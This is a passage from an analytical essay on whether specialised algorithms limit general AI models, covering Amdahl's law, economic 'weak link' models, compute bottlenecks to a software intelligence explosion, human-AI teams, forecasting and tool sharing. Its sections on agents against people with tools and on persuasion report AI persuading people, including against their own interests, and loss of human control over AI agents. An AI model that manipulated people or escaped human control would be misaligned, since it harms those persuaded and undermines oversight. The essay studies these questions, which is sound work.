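*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes PG-LLM, a test of how well thirteen general models predict the effects of mutations on a protein. Each model received the protein's normal sequence, a description of a laboratory experiment and a list of altered sequences to rank by how well they would perform in it. The models had no tools, related proteins to compare or three-dimensional structure. The best general model beat most specialised predictors that also use only the sequence, but it did not match the leading specialist.

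Specialised models are still improving. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports that the predictor VenusREM2 scored a record 0.556 on ProteinGym, the collection that supplied most of the PG-LLM tasks. The previous best was 0.518. The score compares a predicted ranking with the measured one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-6.2's score of 0.57 for ranking mutations in OpenAI's study is not directly comparable, because it covers only the stability of the mutated proteins, while the ProteinGym average includes several other properties. Still, it suggests that the specialised models' lead might not last. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 can already predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as models trained for that purpose.

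Weather forecasting is much further out of reach for a model that works in text, mainly because of the amount of output required rather than the intelligence. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) predicts 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at different heights, at about a million points around the globe. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps contains more than nine billion numbers, and GraphCast produces them in under a minute on one chip. If a language model wrote each number as a single token, at $10 per million tokens, one forecast would cost over $90,000 and would probably be out of date before the model had finished. A general AI would therefore need to run GraphCast or build something like it.

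### When it pays to call a specialist

The amount of repeated calculation in a task seems to matter most to how general models compare with specialised systems. Chess engines and weather models do a simple operation an enormous number of times, and a language model uses far too much computation for each repetition. An olympiad proof needs a few good ideas and perhaps two pages of text. Finding one may take considerable computation, but most of it goes on deciding what to try next, which is hard to turn into a short, fast routine.

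If a specialised program costs *F* to build and *s* per answer, and a general model costs *g* per answer, the specialist is cheaper overall once the number of answers exceeds

*F* / (*g* − *s*).

Suppose a specialised program costs $100,000 to build and 0.01 cents per answer to run, while an equally accurate general model costs one cent per answer. The program pays for itself after about 10 million answers, so a delivery company that needs a few thousand a year would spend less using the general model. If a coding agent can build the same program for $1,000, it pays for itself after about 101,000 answers. Better general models may therefore lead to *more* specialised software, because smaller jobs would justify a program of their own. Stockfish already exists and anyone can download it, so it costs almost nothing to set up and is cheaper than a general model from the first move.

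The calculation assumes that the answers are equally good, but sometimes only the specialist's are good enough. A proof checker that occasionally accepts a false proof is of limited use however little it costs to run, and a chess player has to make legal moves. Binder design can tolerate many more failures because a laboratory tests the candidates anyway, so a hit rate of 11% may be acceptable if each test is cheap.

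The available data can favour either general or specialised systems. AlphaZero could generate as many practice games as its computing power allowed, and Lean can check any number of attempted proofs, so in both fields a system can improve without needing people to supply examples. Evidence about which proteins bind is much scarcer, because someone has to make and test each protein. One public collection that Anthropic used to choose its scoring method contains 3,532 designs, of which 391 bind. With so little data, a general model may benefit from what it has read about biology and chemistry, while a specialised system benefits from having the structure of the problem built into it.

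Szabo's market forecast has held up better than premise 2, though not quite as he expected. In September 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences, available to eligible organisations worldwide. Buyers evidently still want specialised products. But GPT-Rosalind gets its ability to write code and use tools from the general model GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026).

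Even where premise 2 is true, it puts little direct limit on a general AI that is allowed to use tools. Gemini 4 Carbon plays chess like a club player on its own. When allowed to call Stockfish, it could play as well as Stockfish for a fraction of a cent in extra computing. A ten-year-old using Stockfish on a phone could play equally well.

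## How much one unimproved part limits the whole

A general AI and a ten-year-old play chess equally well with Stockfish because the engine does all the work that affects the result. Most tasks also involve general work, such as stating the problem and judging the answer, which an AI could do better than people. Premise 5 of the bottleneck argument is that this work can add only a bounded advantage. If the shared part is essential and can't improve, the advantage usually is bounded, but the bound can be anything from a few per cent to a factor of hundreds.

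### Amdahl's law

Suppose a delivery company takes an hour to plan tomorrow's routes, and the solver runs for 12 minutes of that hour. An AI that did the other 48 minutes of work instantly would still wait 12 minutes for the solver, so it would finish the job only five times as fast.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967. Let *p* be the share of the time that the shared algorithm takes. If that algorithm becomes *a* times as fast and the general work becomes *g* times as fast, the two parts take *p*/*a* and (1 − *p*)/*g* of the original time. The whole task speeds up by a factor of

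1 / (*p*/*a* + (1 − *p*)/*g*).

For the delivery company, *p* is 0.2.

| Speed of general work | Speed-up with the same solver | Speed-up with a solver 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 times as fast | 3.6 | 10 |
| 100 times as fast | 4.8 | 36 |
| Instantaneous | 5 | 50 |

Once the general work is fast, the solver takes up nearly all the remaining time, so improving it matters much more. Making the solver ten times as fast cuts the original one-hour job by 18%, but if the general work is already instantaneous, it makes the whole job ten times as fast. An AI that can write faster algorithms therefore gains most from doing so when the old ones take up most of its time.

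Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers often take on bigger jobs. An AI that worked 100 times as fast could do 80 hours' worth of general work in the 48 minutes the company now spends on it, such as asking every customer which delivery times would suit them. This works only if the extra work doesn't need extra solver time. If the AI has to run the solver again for every new idea, the fivefold cap applies again.

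*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, applies the same arithmetic to an AI system that depends on two algorithms, where the total compute needed is the sum of what each uses. If AI research improves only one of them, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, because the other soon uses nearly all the compute. As an example of an algorithm with little room to improve, they give a chip routine that already runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve at most twofold.

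### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law treats each part as a fixed amount of work, but in practice more of one input can often make up for less of another. A planner who describes the problem well may need less solver time. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like vans and drivers.

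The usual formula is the constant-elasticity (CES) production function. With equal weights, it is

*Y* = (½*K*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is output, *K* is the input that stays fixed and *L* is general reasoning. All three start at 1. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (½/*K* + ½/*L*),

which is Amdahl's law for a task split evenly between two parts. As *L* grows without limit, ½/*L* disappears and output approaches 2. If σ is 0.8, *r* is −0.25, and output approaches (½)⁻⁴ = 16.

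The next table shows output when general reasoning increases and the other input doesn't.

| σ | Twice as much reasoning | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |

The cap is 2 to the power of σ/(1 − σ), and the exponent rises steeply as σ approaches 1, but the first column hardly changes. A researcher who has only seen reasoning double would have to measure output to within about 1% to tell an elasticity of 0.8, which implies a cap of 16, from one of 0.9, which implies a cap of 512. The elasticity may also change as reasoning improves, since the same formula may not describe both a doubling and a thousandfold increase.

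The cap also depends on the weights. If the fixed input has a weight of *w* instead of ½, the cap is (1/*w*)^(σ/(1 − σ)). A weight of 0.2 gives a cap of 5 when σ is 0.5, as in the delivery example, and 625 when σ is 0.8.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the tasks left to people can hold back growth. Growth can become explosive if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

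Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify these "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Most estimates for labour and machinery lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but they argue that the figure for individual tasks should be lower, because those estimates also reflect companies changing which tasks machines do. They also note that chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This fits an elasticity below 1, at which an input takes a smaller share of spending as it becomes abundant.

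Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if all the tasks now done by software became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less than 1% with an elasticity of 0.3. If the tasks done by half of all paid labour, which account for a third of GDP, became infinitely productive instead, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple with 0.75.

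The bottleneck argument concerns the opposite case, in which software stays the same and everything else improves. If software is a fixed 2% of the economy and the other 98% becomes unlimited, the same formula caps the gain at 50-fold with an elasticity of 0.5 and about fivefold with 0.3. In this model, software is a much looser constraint than the human and physical work around it. The comparison is rough because spending can understate how much a tool matters. PyVRP is free, for example, so a company's spending on it doesn't show how much the company would lose without it.

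The historical half of the study shows that economies escape weak links by moving tasks from people to machines that are improving quickly. If American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. An AI that can learn most kinds of work could take over many more tasks from people than one that only makes existing software faster.

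Jones and Tonetti still expect the process to be slow. If AI continues the historical pattern, the economy in their model grows at only 2.5% a year in 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. A weakness of the study is that they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, machines improved faster than workers by at least 0.1 percentage points a year, rather than at least 3.6.

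Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to differing views of weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen sooner. The two sides disagree at least as much about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks as about the mathematics of bottlenecks.

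The same cap does not apply to destruction. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone with an AI superhuman only at software engineering could do enormous harm by hacking the financial system.

### Would scarce computing power hold back AI research?

AI research is the most closely studied case in which reasoning is plentiful but another input is fixed. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose AI supplies a huge number of excellent researchers while the number of chips stays the same. If better algorithms then made the AI better at finding further improvements, and progress kept accelerating, the result would be a "software intelligence explosion".

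Epoch AI argued in 2025 that an intelligence explosion might soon end. One study of American manufacturing had found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and machinery. If AI research is similar, and both inputs have equal weights, even unlimited researchers could make progress only five or six times as fast as today.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varies only about twofold, while an explosion would involve increases of many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead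 of the typical one.

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, not computing power as such. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. Davidson rejects the possible objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Over the past decade, the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing, so the number of such experiments fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that labs can learn from smaller experiments, though it doesn't show how much smaller they can be.

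He concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, a judgement based on conversations with researchers, not a measurement. That range implies a cap of at least 32-fold, and within it scarce computing hardly affects the early stages. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He defined such an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in "effective" training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year on the same hardware.

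The equal weights are also questionable. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. By the same formula, billions of superintelligences in that world could work only a few times as fast as Bob, but today's labs already do far better than that. The formula gives a sensible cap only if we know how scarce computing and researchers are at the start.

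In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, one per company per year, and checked how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory answers. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace computing. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly the same size became more expensive relative to a researcher. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable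 from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data aren't good enough to show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year in which final training runs took only 10% of the computing for research and development. The figures may differ partly because of different definitions. An error in the assumed ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Their first estimate drops from above 1 to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated another way.

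How far small experiments can replace large ones is disputed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and validate. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version replies that researchers first found three of the largest advances, including the transformer, in experiments about ten million times smaller than the leading training runs at the time of the comment. On this view, a small experiment is enough if it can show that an idea will work at scale, even if the benefit is small in the experiment itself.

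The scarce input could also be people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. If AI does a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing for them, research can speed up by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

With Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61, the cap is about 6-fold when AI does half the tasks, 370-fold when it does 90%, and 130,000-fold when it does 99%. The cap rises so steeply partly because all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks. If nine tenths of them had stayed where they were, the cap at 90% would be only about 37-fold.

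So an explosion doesn't require AI to take over every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that it probably does shrink fast enough. The tighter constraint is how quickly the computing needed to run AI falls, because that determines how many automated researchers a fixed number of chips can support. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, which Davidson and his critics were arguing about.

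Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%, and it seems to be rising. They consider Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and suggest, among other things, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

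### What kind of limit it is

A step can be slow because no better algorithm exists, because there are too few chips, or because it takes place outside a computer. The bottleneck argument describes only the first case, which affects everyone equally and which nobody can fix with more money or intelligence. Sorting by comparisons is close to this limit, and so is a chip routine that already runs near the hardware's maximum speed.

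A shortage of computing power affects whoever has the fewest chips. Two agents with the same solver can get very different results if one runs it on a thousand times as many machines, provided running time doesn't grow too steeply with the size of the problem. Computing capacity is also growing quickly, so a cap based on today's chips won't last. The dispute about AI research is mostly about this kind of limit, and it provides little support for the claim that shared *algorithms* hold AI back.

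Limits outside computing are often the most restrictive. If planning routes takes one hour and driving them takes eight, instant planning makes the whole job only 12.5% faster. A perfect solver could also shorten the drive by finding better routes, but only as far as the roads allow.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think limits of this sort will limit how quickly AI changes society. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery took four years and trials six, instant discovery would bring a drug to patients only 1.7 times as fast.

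Kapoor and his co-authors call bottlenecks the "starting point" for analysis, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators could work differently. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove all such obstacles and people who treat present institutions as fixed.

The argument that one unimproved part limits the whole is about speed, and a limit on speed doesn't necessarily limit what AI can eventually achieve. A good drug that needs six years of clinical trials still reaches patients, and if AI designs a thousand of them at once, they can all go through trials in the same six years, given enough patients, doctors and money. But trials also limit how fast AI can learn, because if the results of each trial determine what to test next, three rounds take 18 years, however quickly the AI thinks in between.

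### Going round the slow part

All these caps assume that an AI does the work much as people do now. A capable AI could instead change the method, the problem or the mix of inputs. Faster reasoning can make such changes worthwhile even when nobody would have considered them before.

Suppose a company can plan next month's deliveries in two ways. The usual method relies heavily on the solver. The alternative needs much less solver time, but somebody has to work out by hand which of the city's districts can share a van.

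| | Usual method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Solver time | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| General work by people | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| Total with people | 10 hours | 20.5 hours |
| Total if an AI does the general work 100 times as fast | 2 hours 5 minutes | 42 minutes |

People sensibly choose the usual method. The solver takes a fifth of the time, so by Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else can make this method at most five times as fast. But the AI switches to the alternative and, with the same solver, finishes about 14 times as fast as the people did.

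Economies seem to do something similar over time. Davidson notes that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery tend to be higher over longer periods. He cites Charles Jones's suggestion that people gradually invent production methods suited to whatever has become plentiful. This can take human companies decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. That is plausible for work done entirely on computers, but much less so for factories.

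Changing the problem can help more than changing the method, as with the earlier example of the parcel locker. One way to change the mix of inputs is to move people to the tasks that machines can't yet do, as in Tadepalli's model. Forethought similarly argues that if training data becomes scarce, AI researchers can look for learning methods that need less of it.

Replacing a step helps only if the substitute uses less of the scarce input than the original step did. Davidson mentions the idea that enough AIs could, in principle, replace a computational experiment by reasoning through its calculations themselves. But AIs also run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would take far more computing than running the experiment.

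An agent can therefore avoid a bottleneck when another route's slowest step is faster than the bottleneck, and the agent can find that route and is free to take it. Davidson calls this a "strongest link" situation because one good route is enough. Scarce computing would stop AI research from accelerating only if it held back every promising approach, including small experiments, better experimental design and improved use of existing models.

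Sometimes every route to a goal contains the same slow step. A company that wants to know how a new drug affects people after five years can look for early signs in their blood, but it first needs evidence that those signs predict the later effects. Without that evidence, somebody has to wait the five years. Similarly, if the law requires a two-year trial, a cleverer AI can design a better trial or argue for a different law, but the trial will still take two years unless the law changes.

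## Whether people with the same tools keep up

Premise 4 of the bottleneck argument is that people have the specialised algorithms too. Anyone can run PyVRP or Stockfish, so the software alone gives a general AI no advantage. The AI could still get ahead by using the same software faster or better than people do, or by having software that people lack.

### Agents against people with tools

In AI Impacts' essay on AI risk, Katja Grace argues that any future AI agent will have to outperform people with the best tools of their time. Those tools may include AI that produces answers or designs without pursuing goals of its own. If people keep getting such tools as fast as agents improve, agents may never have an overwhelming lead on important tasks. Grace does not claim that people would win, but a smaller gap would make it easier to slow or prevent a loss of human control, for instance by subsidising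 human involvement.

Grace gives three reasons why an agent might still do better than a person with a tool:

- There may be no equivalent tool, if training a system to do the task always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal at every step. A lawyer might ask a search program for cases about late deliveries, while an agent drafting the whole argument could notice halfway through that it needs cases about spoiled goods.
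- Using an ability of one's own is smoother than using a tool. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally does it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

Grace expects the last advantage to matter mainly for brief, unimportant tasks. Quick mental arithmetic helps people buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to find a calculator. On this view, agents would lead in fast-changing situations, while people with tools might still do most large, one-off tasks, such as advanced science.

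How much this supports premise 4 depends on what counts as a tool. If people can keep up using solvers, databases and other ordinary software, the premise is well supported. If they need general AI to keep up, then general AI can do things that civilisation could not do without it, which largely contradicts the bottleneck argument.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that this is nearly true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. I think the objection is right, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a ten-year-old who copies Stockfish's moves is as good at chess as Stockfish.

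### The cost of the human link

Szabo pointed out in 2011 that information passes very slowly between people and computers. Programmers spent most of their time on user interfaces and on getting data into a usable form, rather than on a program's inner workings. He saw this partly as a limit on machines, since almost everything people had written down was nearly meaningless to a computer.

Language models have removed much of that obstacle, although people read no faster than they did in 2011. The models can read a bakery's email and turn it into constraints for a solver, though they sometimes leave out a constraint.

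A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute. The Claude model that found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT wrote 14 million tokens in the process, or roughly 10.5 million words, which would take about 730 hours, or 18 working weeks, to read. Lean can check the proof, so people can trust the result without reading everything the model wrote, but anyone who wanted to guide the search would have to keep up with it as it ran.

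How much a person slows the work depends mostly on how often it has to stop for them. PyVRP took about 38 minutes to plan routes for 500 customers, so ten minutes of typing and reading would add about a quarter to that time. An engineer might instead want to test 10,000 versions of a machine part in a simulator that takes one second per version, with each result affecting what to try next. The simulator would need less than three hours, but if the engineer took 30 seconds to read each result and choose the next version, that would add 83 hours.

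The engineer could avoid the delay by writing a script to make the choices, but only if they can state the rule in advance. When each choice needs judgement, a system that can both judge and run the simulator works much faster.

This is a problem for Grace's claim about large tasks. A large financial decision may need only one calculation, but a research project can involve thousands of small decisions, and a short delay in each can add up to most of the project's time.

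### When the human stopped helping in chess

Chess is the usual reply to Grace because people and machines have had decades to work together at it. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. He drew the first such match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in 1998. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 when neither used a computer. Two short matches are weak evidence, but the results are what we would expect if a shared tool cancels some of the stronger player's advantage.

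People with the same tools don't always get the same results. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament in which grandmasters also used engines. The amateurs were better at choosing which positions to examine and at comparing the engines' answers. The factoring records of September 2026 also came from making better use of public software.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, people had stopped adding anything to the play of the best chess computers by around 2013, although Kasparov kept arguing until at least 2017 that a human-computer team could beat the strongest computer alone. That would mean people remained useful for about 16 years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match. The 2013 date is approximate because strong engines draw so often that a small human contribution is hard to detect.

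A person's help can become harmful as an AI improves. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 of the AI's decisions, correcting 60% of its mistakes but also wrongly changing 5% of its correct answers.

| Correct answers from the AI alone | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Correct answers from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 60 | 45 | 915 |
| 990 | 6 | 50 | 946 |

The person is equally skilled in both rows. In the second row the AI makes very few mistakes, so most of the person's changes replace right answers with wrong ones. At these rates, the review helps only if the AI is right less than about 92% of the time. Above that, a sensible person would stop overruling the AI, and the team would do as well as the AI alone, but only because the person had stopped contributing.

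### Experiments with human–AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

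Whether a person and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which of them was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. People who know a subject well seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI. Teams also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions, although few of the experiments tested content creation.

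Most of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, and the people tested often had little practice with them. Better training and design could improve the teams' results, but as AI gets stronger, people alone outperform it on fewer tasks, so the unfavourable case becomes more common.

### Doctors with textbooks and doctors with AI

Medical diagnosis provides one of the few direct tests of people with ordinary tools against AI. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 22, 2026) reported results for a system called MAI-DxO, tested mainly on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters that multiple-choice tests are unrealistic because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." In the new test, the doctor or the AI therefore starts with a few facts and has to ask for everything else,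 including examination and laboratory results.

KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order. After each result, the tool revises its list of possible diagnoses and plans the next step.

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, so these ordinary tools closed only 14 points of the 61-point gap. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money still scored 81%, so the AI's advantage didn't come from ordering every available test.

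The comparison is less favourable to AI than it looks. The physicians were generalists working alone. EconoTimes notes that the study did not include teams of specialists, though a hospital would usually consult specialists about a baffling patient. The cases were also simulations, so the scores don't measure whether patients would recover more often. Microsoft plans to compare the system with doctors on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

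An earlier Google test of AMIE, a medical language model, on 302 cases from the same journal also included doctors who used the model. Twenty doctors first listed possible diagnoses unaided. They then revised their lists using search engines and standard references, either with or without AMIE. A list counted as correct if its first ten entries included the right diagnosis.

| | Google's AMIE | Microsoft's MAI-DxO |
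|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 34% | 22% |
| Doctors with references | 44% | 36% |
| Doctors with the AI | 52% | – |
| AI alone | 59% | 83% |

The two columns are not comparable, because Google gave the doctors the whole case at once and accepted ten guesses. Within Google's test, access to search closed about two fifths of the gap between unaided doctors and AMIE, and access to AMIE closed about seven tenths. Doctors with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, either because they rejected its correct suggestions or because they didn't ask the questions that would have produced them.

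Neither test suggests that individual doctors can keep up with ordinary software alone. Doctors with AI come closer, but in Google's test they would have done better by submitting AMIE's list instead of their own.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people add little to a chess engine, which they attribute to speed, but they expect other fields to be different. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of what happens in the world is random, and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

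The mathematics of forecasting shows how such a limit would work. Researchers often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Some forecasting error comes from uncertainty that no forecaster can reduce without better information. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster would say 70% and have an average squared error of 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% would average 0.22. With the same information, an AI could reduce the second forecaster's error by less than 5%, however intelligent it was.

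But nobody knows the true probabilities, and how random an event looks depends on what the forecaster understands. Without satellites and weather models, a forecaster might put the chance of rain in three days at 50%, for an average score of 0.25. With them, the forecaster might justifiably say 90%, which lowers the average to 0.09. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more generally that people cannot tell from their present understanding how random the world is. This is a good reason to doubt that forecasters have reached a limit, but not to think they are far from one.

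The essay also cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares language models with the public and with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Models had already overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the superforecasters, a gap equal to roughly a year of recent progress. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters by mid-2027.

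These figures don't support the essay's view that the prediction is already failing. Matching superforecasters is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them, and Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about teams with tools. If people are near the limit, models should improve quickly until they match the superforecasters and then slow down. A straight-line projection can't show whether that slowdown will happen.

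People may also remain useful for longer in forecasting than in chess, because averaging forecasts can cancel out errors. Suppose a person's errors are independent of the AI's and their average squared size is *h* times as large. The best weighted average of the two forecasts then has *h* / (1 + *h*) times the AI's squared error. If the person and the AI are equally good, averaging halves the squared error. If *h* is 4, it removes a fifth, and if *h* is 20, about a twentieth. The real benefit is probably smaller, since people and AIs rely on the same news and often make the same mistakes.

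### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but the evidence here is less favourable to them. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 debated people online. When it had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) set a much higher standard in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Their AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Canvassers raise donations for a living, so this is strong evidence that AI can outperform trained people at persuasion in general.

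The canvassing result is weaker evidence about self-interest, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection in 2025 to an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to suicides linked to chatbots, which are much more serious, but these cases don't show whether a human manipulator would have had less influence.

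The canvassing result also doesn't show how well a canvasser would do with an AI suggesting what to say. They might close much of the gap, as Google's doctors did, although they would have to read each suggestion and deliver it convincingly while the other person waited. If they did keep up, it would be with the help of that AI rather than simple automated tools.

### Whether the tools stay shared

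The comparisons so far assume that people can get whatever tools the AI has. They often can, after a delay. *AI is Not Normal Technology* contrasts AlphaFold's accuracy of about 90% at predicting protein structures with about 40% for humans. Those humans were research groups using specialised software, so the comparison shows a new tool overtaking older ones. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's code about eight months after announcing the result, and the same groups could then use it.

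A constant delay produces a constant lead if progress is steady. If the best tool improves by a factor of *g* each year and the public gets it *L* years late, its owner leads by a factor of *g* to the power of *L*. With a half-year delay, the lead is about 1.4-fold if tools double in quality each year and 3.2-fold if they improve tenfold. The lead therefore grows when progress speeds up, even if companies release their tools just as promptly.

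Companies have good reasons to release most of what they develop. An unreleased invention earns nothing until somebody uses it, and a lead from unreleased models can be short. In olympiad mathematics, other companies caught up within a year. Grace expects AI systems' intellectual work to be mostly for sale, like people's work, so that it adds to the knowledge and technology available to everyone.

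Cryptography is an important exception. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had also told the US government about the weaknesses they found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

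Premise 4 can fail even when everyone has the same software. A bank and an attacker may use identical encryption programs, but the attacker has a large advantage if the bank doesn't know about a flaw that the attacker has found. The more dangerous a discovery is, the stronger the case for keeping it secret, so the tools that would give the largest advantage may be the least likely to spread.

Such discoveries may not stay secret for long. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume they will stay within one country or a few laboratories. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, which supports her argument.

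A secret tool also doesn't necessarily give AI a lead over people. If Anthropic's staff can use a restricted model, the lead belongs to Anthropic and those it shares the results with, who are all part of human civilisation. Society could become very unequal while people still direct the most capable tools.

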